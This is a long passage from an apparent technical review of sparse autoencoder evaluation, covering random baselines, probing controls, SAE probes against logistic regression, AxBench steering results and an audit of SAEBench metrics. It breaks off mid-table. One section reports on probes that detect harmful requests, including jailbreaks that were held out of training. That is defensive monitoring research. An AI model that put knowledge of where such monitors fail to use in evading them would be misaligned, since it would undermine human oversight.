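According to the paper's summary, the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all the metrics. The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder, which does badly at editing, and the editing score comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which does worse at probing.

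Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests also count against the word "match". Across both models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. The remaining comparisons don't establish equality, because three seeds give little power to detect a difference. The 0.03 gap in probing is about as large as the spread between seeds, and Chanin found that the benchmark's scores are noisy in general. The interpretability scores come from a single run.

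The first version of the paper by Korznikov and colleagues, from February 2026, concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The ICML 2026 abstract concludes more narrowly that current metrics cannot confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and the evidence supports this claim better.

### Which baseline is trivial?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is also the least random. At the limit of the constraint, a dictionary direction is

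d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is the random starting direction and u is a direction at right angles to it that training can choose. The learned part has a length of 0.6, which is large in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's 2,304. The cosine between two random directions there is typically about 0.02. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature, the number in this dictionary, would have a cosine of only about 0.1. A soft-frozen direction can reach about 0.6 with almost any feature.

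Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ that any soft-frozen direction can reach an arbitrary feature. This rules out an exact match, but a cosine similarity of 0.6 may be enough for many purposes.

Their stricter versions are better evidence. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the learned part to a length of 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69. The editing score fell only to 0.68, and the score for probing with one latent only to 0.64. The editing and probing scores therefore depend only weakly on how far the dictionary directions can move.

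Part of the reason is that some of the metrics do not use the decoder. The interpretability score and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire, which depends on the encoder. The Frozen Decoder and Soft-Frozen Decoder still train the encoder, so their high scores on these two metrics do not show that random features score well.

The Frozen Encoder is the right null baseline for these metrics, and the trained SAE has a clearer lead over it. Only about 30% of the BatchTopK Frozen Encoder's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. For probing with one latent, the Frozen Encoder scored 0.64 and the trained SAE 0.72. Chance is 0.5, so random firing patterns achieved more than 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck. Picking the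 best match from many candidates inflates MCC for random codes in the same way.

For metrics that use the directions, the Frozen Decoder is the most relevant baseline, and it falls well short on both reconstruction and editing. Its editing score of 0.55 is only slightly above the score of about 0.5 that an edit that changed nothing would get for preserving everything except the target.

In one failed run, a Frozen Decoder SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet its editing score was 0.485. The fully trained SAE scored only 0.527 on the same layer, so the editing metric could hardly distinguish a working SAE from a broken one there. This result supports Korznikov and colleagues' criticism of the metrics more directly than their main comparison does.

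Even the Frozen Decoder uses some information about the data. In the version reported in the table, its random directions come from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations, so they favour the directions in which the activations vary most. When the random directions are drawn uniformly from all directions instead, explained variance falls from 0.57 to 0.43.

No baseline in the language-model experiments has both a random encoder and a random decoder. Korznikov and colleagues did compare fully random SAEs with trained ones on CLIP, a model that links images and text, but only by looking at the images that activated each latent. The trained latents seemed clearer in two of the four layers and ambiguous in the other two.

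The Soft-Frozen Decoder may be more useful as a model of early training than as a random baseline. After 5% of its training, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, close to its final 0.86, and most of its directions were still near their starting points. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes a similar pattern in a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but dictionaries learned from different seeds kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs and ended up 2.44 times as similar as random dictionaries. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well long before its features settle. This is a reason to distrust reconstruction scores, but it isn't evidence that the final features are meaningless.

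### A protocol for new SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues recommend four steps for anyone who uses standard metrics to argue that a new type of SAE learns meaningful features:

1. Train all three frozen baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings. Draw the Frozen Decoder's directions from the covariance of the activations, and those of the other two evenly from all of space.
2. Score the new SAE and the baselines on every metric used in the argument.
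3. Repeat with several seeds where possible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single verdict.

Each SAE in their experiments took about 12 hours to train on one graphics card, so the baselines would add about 36 hours per seed. The last step matters because each baseline randomises something different. The Frozen Decoder, for example, has a fully trained encoder, so a tie with it on interpretability would not show that a new SAE's latents fire at random.

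The protocol does not specify how large a gap is enough. It tests only the features, since all the baselines use activations from a trained language model. A researcher who wants to claim that the features reflect what the model learned would also need Heap and colleagues' comparison with a random network.

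## Probing tests with simple baselines and shifted data

Probing tests compare methods by the accuracy of their probes. Probes on SAE features have mostly been less accurate than ordinary classifiers, both on data similar to the training set and on data unlike it. How much this counts against SAEs depends on how strong the competing classifier is, who chose the new data, and whether predicting known properties is the right use for an SAE.

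### Control tasks and selectivity

Probes need a control of their own, because a flexible classifier can learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on part-of-speech tagging. Their probes predicted one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb, for each word in a sentence, using the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They built the control task as follows:

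1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. If "dog" draws "preposition", it is a preposition everywhere.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels.
4. Report selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

The random tags follow no rule, so a probe can only predict them by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

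| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one. High selectivity means the probe could not have scored as well by memorising one arbitrary tag per word. Low selectivity shows only that the probe had the capacity to memorise the real task, not that it did so. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably increase selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

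Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that probes can identify words more easily from that layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out a flaw in the control. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control, but not for real tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where this matters. A probe that works by prompting the language model reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the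 paper's other tests had ranked it best. Activations contain word identity, which is enough to look up the random labels, even though control tasks assume that activations contain no information about them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative measure that needs less tuning. The measure is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, so a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule scores worse.

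Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to whichever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the positional shortcut and removes everything else. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

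### SAEs against ordinary classifiers

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents are better probe inputs than raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each text, they took Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token. An SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

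To guard against lucky winners among the many SAEs and settings, Kantamneni and colleagues used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows":

1. Train every available method on the training data.
2. Pick the method with the highest AUROC on validation data.
3. Report that method's AUROC on the test data.
4. Do this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compare the results.

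The difference in test performance with and without SAE probes shows what a practitioner would gain from having them. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding a candidate can lower test performance when that candidate scores best on the validation data by chance.

They had expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, where a basis of meaningful concepts might keep a probe from fitting noise. They tried four:

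- **Little data:** 2 to 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** 5% to 95% positive examples.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Covariate shift:** test texts of a different kind from the training texts.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when data was scarce, classes were imbalanced or labels were noisy. Under covariate shift, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. For label noise and covariate shift, the validation data does not resemble the test data and so cannot be used to pick a method. In those two conditions, the researchers compared logistic regression with one SAE probe fixed in advance.

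The researchers used eight shifted datasets. Two were existing "extreme" versions of grammar and logical entailment tests. For three others, the researchers changed the language of the test texts. The last three concern historical figures, and for these they changed how names were written or replaced the figures with cartoon characters.

In one of the translated tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" did this in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on French text was 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase. The description was accurate for English but misleading as a general account of the latent, and no test on English text could have revealed this. Removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant improved performance on some tasks, but by much less than it had dropped, so spurious latents were not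 the main cause of the drop.

### How the early gains disappeared

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels first reported a more favourable result in a post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!". They later added a correction that their results were now "substantially more negative". Logistic regression had turned out to work just as well, even on the case studies that had excited them most.

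They also traced how a weak baseline can produce an apparent gain. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Their probes used each latent's maximum over all tokens in the text, and their baseline took the maximum of each raw activation dimension in the same way. This looks fair, but a single raw dimension has no particular meaning, so its maximum is not very informative. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better baseline, which computes

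[softmax over tokens of (x_t · q)] · [x_t · v].

The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v reads the concept from it. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won changed as follows:

| SAE probe | Competitor | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Best of both | Best of last token and learned weighting | 8.7% |

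Most of the gain in the middle row came from giving the SAE probe the whole text while the competing probe got only one token. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that SAE probes might still outperform the baselines after more work, but they argue that researchers should put equal effort into improving the baselines.

Probing performance rose slightly across eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. Newer designs had improved on reconstruction loss, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that this metric may be a poor proxy for performance on useful tasks.

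### Harmful intent and new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a task closer to deployment. Their probes had to detect whether a user's request was harmful, including when it came with a jailbreak (text meant to get past the model's refusals).

The training set combined harmful requests from one benchmark with harmless ones from another. The shifted test set drew requests from different sources and altered them in different ways. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, and two others appeared only in the test. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, the team put the weaker ones in training to make the test harder. The team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. Two such transformations appeared in training, and the test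 added two new ones, such as asking for synonyms of the key words.

A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the original data and 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes on about 20 SAE latents were also nearly perfect on the original data but clearly worse on the shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the raw activations, performance fell by 0.002 on the original data and 0.048 on the shifted data, so the information the SAE had discarded mattered mainly on the shifted data.

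No method can improve meaningfully on 0.999, so this test could only show whether SAEs kept up. The linear probe also had some help from an SAE. While inspecting its latents, the team noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, and they removed this and other formatting differences before training any probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned the formatting and generalised less well.

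Smith and colleagues are unsure why the SAE probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case probes on even a perfect SAE would do poorly, or current SAEs may lack the right latents. They decided to give SAE research lower priority because of this and several parallel negative results.

### AxBench

One of those results comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tests both detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. Steering means changing the activations during generation so that the output expresses the concept. The benchmark takes 500 concepts per layer from the published descriptions of SAE latents. A language model then writes texts with and without each concept. The detection test also includes hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense.

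The simplest steering method is difference-in-means. It averages the activations over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and adds a multiple of the resulting direction to the model's activations. A language model rates each steered response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The table gives average scores over four layers of two Gemma-2 models.

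| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting beat every other method at steering by a wide margin. Difference-in-means beat the SAE, but both scored low, and difference-in-means won on only 58.7% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win.

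The SAE's poor detection score was largely due to its automatic descriptions, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge tend to be shallow. Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised its AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. The word-count classifier, which doesn't use the model's activations, scored 0.914. Most concepts in the synthetic texts can therefore be identified from vocabulary alone, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a method can read a model's internal state. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst methods for steering, so success on one task is poor evidence of success on the other.

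### Replications and a partial reversal in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They matched SAE latents to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best-matching pairs that passed their filters, and steered Gemma-2-9B with those latents. On several forums, the SAE's overall score came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, but prompting still scored higher. On the component of the score that measures how well the output expresses the concept, SAE steering scored almost as high as prompting on the same tags.

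That last comparison is good evidence that bad descriptions had lowered SAEs' scores. The comparison with LoRA is weaker because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure selects both concepts and latents, keeping those that an SAE represents best. Prompting also scored higher on their simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also found cases in which the judging model gave no points for a concept that was plainly present, which casts some doubt on every AxBench score.

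The 2026 probing results mostly confirm the earlier ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) compared probes on eight text datasets. On Pythia-70M, SAE latents and raw activations tied at 92.21% accuracy. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE reached 94.63% and raw activations 95.62%. An older technique, which learns a dictionary and then solves a separate optimisation problem for each input, reached 95.79%. It beat the SAE on all eight datasets, but led raw activations by only 0.17 points.

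*SynthSAEBench* (2026) rules out noisy labels as the explanation for the gap. It uses artificial activations built from known features, so every label is correct. Logistic regression detected the most frequent features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

### Which shifts, and who chooses them

A linear probe can look robust or fragile depending on how the test data differ from the training data. Google DeepMind's two new jailbreaks and handful of new sources barely affected a linear probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tests probes for the intent behind a prompt by training them on 28 datasets and testing them on the 29th, holding out each dataset in turn. The best probe's AUROC fell from 0.998 on familiar data to an average of 0.918 on the held-out datasets that contained both classes. The paper attributes this drop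 to the probes learning a mixture of intent and the surface features of particular datasets.

AUROC can also miss a failure that would matter in use. On one held-out dataset, every type of probe in the paper had accuracy below 3%, because the scores had drifted relative to the fixed threshold. Suppose a probe gives harmless prompts in a new dataset scores of 0.6 to 0.7 and harmful ones 0.8 to 0.9. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags every prompt. A suite should therefore report both AUROC and accuracy at a threshold set before the shift.

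Holding out each dataset in turn prevents anyone from picking the shift after seeing how a method behaves. But people still choose the datasets, and the test would be easy if they chose similar ones. Deployment also introduces shifts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, reports that activation probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. Neither the 113 datasets nor the jailbreak test was designed around these conditions.

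Some shifts are more informative because they separate two explanations that fit the training data equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to "doctor" can be distinguished from one that responds to "male" only with texts that include female doctors or men who aren't doctors.

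Barin-Pacela and colleagues built this kind of shift with artificial data. If concept 1 always occurs with concept 2 during training, a probe for concept 1 can rely partly on concept 2. The test then pairs concept 1 with concept 3. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes reached an accuracy of about 0.83 on the new combinations, the older dictionary technique about 0.92, and the same technique with the true dictionary about 0.97. It is therefore possible to do better than linear probes, at least on artificial data. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations. They report that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, an obvious gap that a shared suite could fill.

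When a probe fails on new data, retraining it on that data helps show why. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes often failed on new tasks, but linear probes trained on those tasks worked well. The activations still contained information about correctness, but the relationship between the two had changed. If the retrained probes had failed too, the information would probably have been missing or hard for a linear probe to read.

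### How strong a baseline has to be

A baseline should get every advantage that is not part of the method under test. If the SAE probe uses all the tokens, the baseline should too, and if the baseline uses labelled data, the SAE should be able to use the same data to choose its latents. Both need the same amount of tuning. Unequal access to tokens favoured the SAE in Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, while choosing latents without labelled data put it at a disadvantage in AxBench.

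Detection tests also need many datasets and a baseline that uses the text alone, such as word counts, to show how much of the task requires access to the model. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a new type of SAE clearly outperformed existing ones on the original probing test in SAEBench, but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. SAEBench now offers a test on those datasets as a separate metric, sae-probes.

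### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. In probing and steering, the researcher supplies the concept, and there are already many good ways to act on a known concept. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept, for example to learn what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while adding two numbers. A logistic regression can't be used this way because someone has to choose the concept before training it.

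Smith and colleagues add that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so probes on it should be expected to do worse. This is true with unlimited data, but with ten examples, a good set of concepts could help more than the lost information hurts. Kantamneni and colleagues restricted the training data hoping to find such a case. Smith and colleagues also consider harmful intent exactly the kind of concept that a useful tool should isolate. They write that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat baselines.

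The distinction explains why the researchers who reported negative results found SAEs helpful for inspecting data, but discovery needs baselines too. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find that, in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. They then ran their ordinary logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have led them to the same flaw in the dataset.

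A second case is more favourable to SAEs. One latent seemed to mark ungrammatical sentences in a standard grammar dataset, including many that the dataset labelled as correct. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the result differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them. On those disputed sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right. The researchers later found that logistic regression had also pointed to mislabelled sentences.

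In both cases, the researchers tried the baseline after the SAE, when they already knew what to look for. A fair test of discovery would give each method to people who do not know what the flaw is and compare how often they find it and how long they take.

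## SAEBench and the audit of its metrics

Until late 2024, researchers who designed a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) mostly chose their own tests, so results were hard to compare. SAEBench is an open-source suite that runs the same eight evaluations on any SAE, and it has become the standard way to compare designs. In May 2026 David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, audited its general quality metrics. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of them and that the others are noisier than the field assumes.

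### The shared suite

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out to replace the usual comparison of reconstruction at a given sparsity, which does not guarantee useful latents. Their suite covers:

- loss recovered: how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations;
- automated interpretability, the description-based score discussed earlier;
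- sparse probing: whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept;
- feature absorption: whether a general latent, such as one for words starting with S, fails to fire on some words because more specific latents have taken over;
- unlearning: whether suppressing certain latents removes dangerous biological knowledge but leaves other knowledge intact;
- spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and RAVEL, which test whether different concepts use different latents.

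Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, in three sizes and at six levels of sparsity, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for all of them, so researchers can compare new designs with these SAEs. A March 2025 update to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), the page that launched the project, states that further evaluations had changed some of the early findings.

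Outsiders can score any SAE that has functions to encode and decode activations. According to the package's documentation, *SAE Bench*, a full evaluation takes about two hours per SAE on a consumer graphics card, after three hours of one-off preparation. Karvonen and colleagues invite others to add evaluations. They recommend testing a new design at several levels of sparsity, because many scores depend on sparsity. They chose not to combine the scores into one number, because the weights would be arbitrary.

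SAEBench's most prominent finding was that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsities, although some other SAE types reconstructed activations better. Those five include SCR and TPP, the two metrics that later failed the audit.

### What each test does to the latents

Sparse probing reads the latents without changing them. Like the SAE probes described earlier, it trains a logistic regression on the k latents that best separate texts with and without a concept. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single latent tracks the concept well. The original version uses 35 tasks from five datasets. The later version, *sae-probes*, uses the 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and chooses the probe's regularisation strength by cross-validation.

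SCR deletes latents to see whether a biased probe improves:

1. Train a probe to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. The probe can rely on profession, gender or both.
2. Find the N latents most strongly associated with gender and set them to zero.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy at recognising professions on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.
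4. Calculate (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before)/(accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before).

If the biased probe starts at 60%, the unbiased probe reaches 90% and deletion raises accuracy to 72%, the score is 0.4.

TPP also deletes latents, but it starts from one probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. For each class, it deletes the N latents most relevant to that class's probe. The score is

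(average accuracy lost by the matching probes) − (average accuracy lost by the other probes).

If deleting the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the other probes by 5, the dentist class contributes 0.15 to the TPP score. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks* introduced TPP and automated an earlier version of SCR in which a person chose the latents to delete.

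RAVEL is a causal editing test. To make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, it learns which latent values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then has the model complete sentences about Paris. Its main score, disentanglement, is the average of a cause score (for changing the intended fact) and an isolation score (for preserving other facts).

SCR and TPP scores depend heavily on N, the number of deleted latents. SAEBench tries values from 2 to 500. Karvonen and colleagues emphasised N = 20 and had already noticed that the pattern of results no longer held at N = 500, which they considered too many latents for a person to inspect. Chanin treats N = 10 as the standard setting.

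### Five requirements and three tests

Chanin set five requirements for a good metric:

- It follows the true quality of an SAE wherever that is known.
- It rises as an SAE trains.
- It gives the same SAE nearly the same score under different random seeds.
- It separates different SAEs by more than its own fluctuations.
- It ranks SAEs the same way when a supposedly unimportant setting changes, such as N.

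No single set of SAEs can test all of these, so he ran three experiments. The first rescored a finished SAE with new seeds, the second followed SAEs through training, and the third used artificial data with known features. He left out feature absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning, which needs a different kind of language model.

### Rescoring the same SAE

Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different seeds on the same published SAE, so any variation in the results had to come from the evaluation. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

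This variation determines how far apart two scores must be before the difference means anything. If one score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent scores has a variance of 2σ², even when the two SAEs are equally good. With a known σ, a difference would be significant at the 5% level above 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ. However, five runs give only an estimate s, so the multiplier has to come from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, where it is 2.776 instead of 1.96:

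minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

For sparse probing with one latent, s was 0.009, so two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least 0.035.

| Metric | Mean | s | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
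| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP at N = 10, the minimum reliable difference is larger than the score, so another SAE would need to score more than twice as high to count as better.

Averaging over several seeds lowers the threshold. With S seeds for each SAE, it becomes t × s × √(2/S), where t now has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives about 2.3s for three seeds and 1.5s for five, so three seeds would reduce the threshold for sparse probing with one latent from 0.035 to about 0.020. Chanin states 1.6s and 1.0s for three and five seeds, which are lower than his own formula gives.

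RAVEL's main score varies little between seeds because its two components offset each other. The cause and isolation scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average varied by only 0.001, which is possible only if one falls by almost exactly as much as the other rises. The balance between changing the target fact and preserving the others apparently differs from seed to seed.

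These thresholds are a rough guide for other SAEs. On four published SAEs from three model families, the order of the metrics was similar, but the standard deviation of a given metric could differ by a factor of about two, sometimes more. The thresholds also cover only evaluation noise. They don't include the variation from retraining an SAE with a new seed, which can't be measured by rescoring the same SAE.

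### Scores that fall during training

For the second test, Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Two were BatchTopK SAEs and two were Matryoshka SAEs, with either 50 or 100 active latents per token. He saved checkpoints over 1.5 billion tokens of training and ran the evaluations on each one.

At N = 500, both SCR and TPP declined during training. TPP fell for all four SAEs, by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens. At N = 10, TPP rose for all four, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. A researcher using SCR at its standard setting could therefore conclude that more training had made an ordinary SAE worse.

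Chanin takes the decline at N = 500 to imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. That conclusion is too strong, because he measured these slopes after the first 100 million tokens, so they compare partly trained SAEs with more fully trained ones. In a separate check, an SAE with random weights scored almost zero on both metrics at N = 10. The requirement also assumes that the latents of a real language model's SAE keep improving throughout training, which nobody can verify. Still, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL's main score all rose for every SAE, as did reconstruction quality.

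As a null baseline, Karvonen and colleagues had already trained SAEs on an untrained version of Pythia-1B. These SAEs did much worse than those for the trained network on sparse probing and SCR but, oddly, better on TPP. The researchers cautioned that the two TPP scores are hard to compare because probes on an untrained network start from a lower accuracy.

To measure discriminability, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs by the fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was 14.2 for mean squared reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated interpretability. SCR reached 3.5 to 3.9 at small N, so it separated the SAEs fairly well, but it moved in the wrong direction for two of them. Reconstruction error's lead is unsurprising, because the number of active latents directly affects how well an SAE can reconstruct.

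### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers usually need to compare SAEs that differ much less than these four. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes the training procedure drew at each step, from one to four. He trained each variant for 300 million tokens with three seeds and used nine checkpoints from each run.

For each metric, he split the variance of the scores into three parts: differences between variants, differences between training seeds, and fluctuations between checkpoints. The quantity of interest is

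variant share = V_variant/(V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint).

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 scores on real SAEs exceeded 0.20. Four of them are basic statistics, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three are sae-probes with one latent (0.27), sae-probes with five latents (0.25) and RAVEL disentanglement (0.25). At N = 10, the share was 0.09 for SCR and 0.10 for TPP.

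Even seven may be too many, because the simulated noise was independent for every checkpoint, whereas a training seed shifts all the checkpoints in a run together and can make equally good variants look different. For RAVEL disentanglement, seeds accounted for 0.26 of the variance and variants for 0.25. A standard F-test that treats each training run as one observation gives about 3 × 0.25/0.26 = 2.9, below the 4.07 needed for significance at the 5% level. The same calculation gives about 10 and 8 for the two sae-probes scores, so they remain significant.

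The metrics also differed on which of the similar SAEs was best. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the similar ones. The rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten were negatively correlated (−0.4). For nine metrics, including SCR and TPP at N = 10, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner. Picking winners at random would give three different ones 38% of the time, so Chanin offers this result as an illustration of the noise and not as separate evidence.

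### Artificial data and a perfect oracle

Neither of these tests shows whether a metric measures the right thing. Chanin checked this with *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark he built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. It generates artificial activations as follows:

1. Draw 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions. These are the true features.
2. For each activation, choose which features fire. The most common have a base rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and some tend to occur together.
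3. Apply a hierarchy to about two-thirds of the features. "Golden retriever" can fire only if "dog" does, and "dog" and "bird" cannot fire together.
4. Give each firing feature a random strength cᵢ and add up the directions: a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b, where b is a constant.

On average, about 34 features are active at once. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the authors believe this is also true of SAEs on real language models.

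The main measure of true quality is GT-MCC. It uses the same best one-to-one pairing as the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), but compares each latent's decoder direction wⱼ with a true direction:

GT-MCC = (1/4,096) Σⱼ |wⱼ · d_π(j)|,

where π is the best pairing and all directions have length one. A second measure, GT-F1, checks whether each latent fires at the same times as its matching feature.

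Chanin trained 35 SAEs (five types at seven levels of sparsity) and created artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. He also included the perfect oracle from earlier, built here from the 4,096 most common features, which scores 1 on both measures. The table shows how each metric's ranking of the 35 trained SAEs correlated with GT-MCC. "Covered" features are those same 4,096, which Chanin assumes the SAEs mostly learn. Scores for the rarer features are a control and should not follow SAE quality.

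| Test | Covered features | Rarer features |
|---|---|---|
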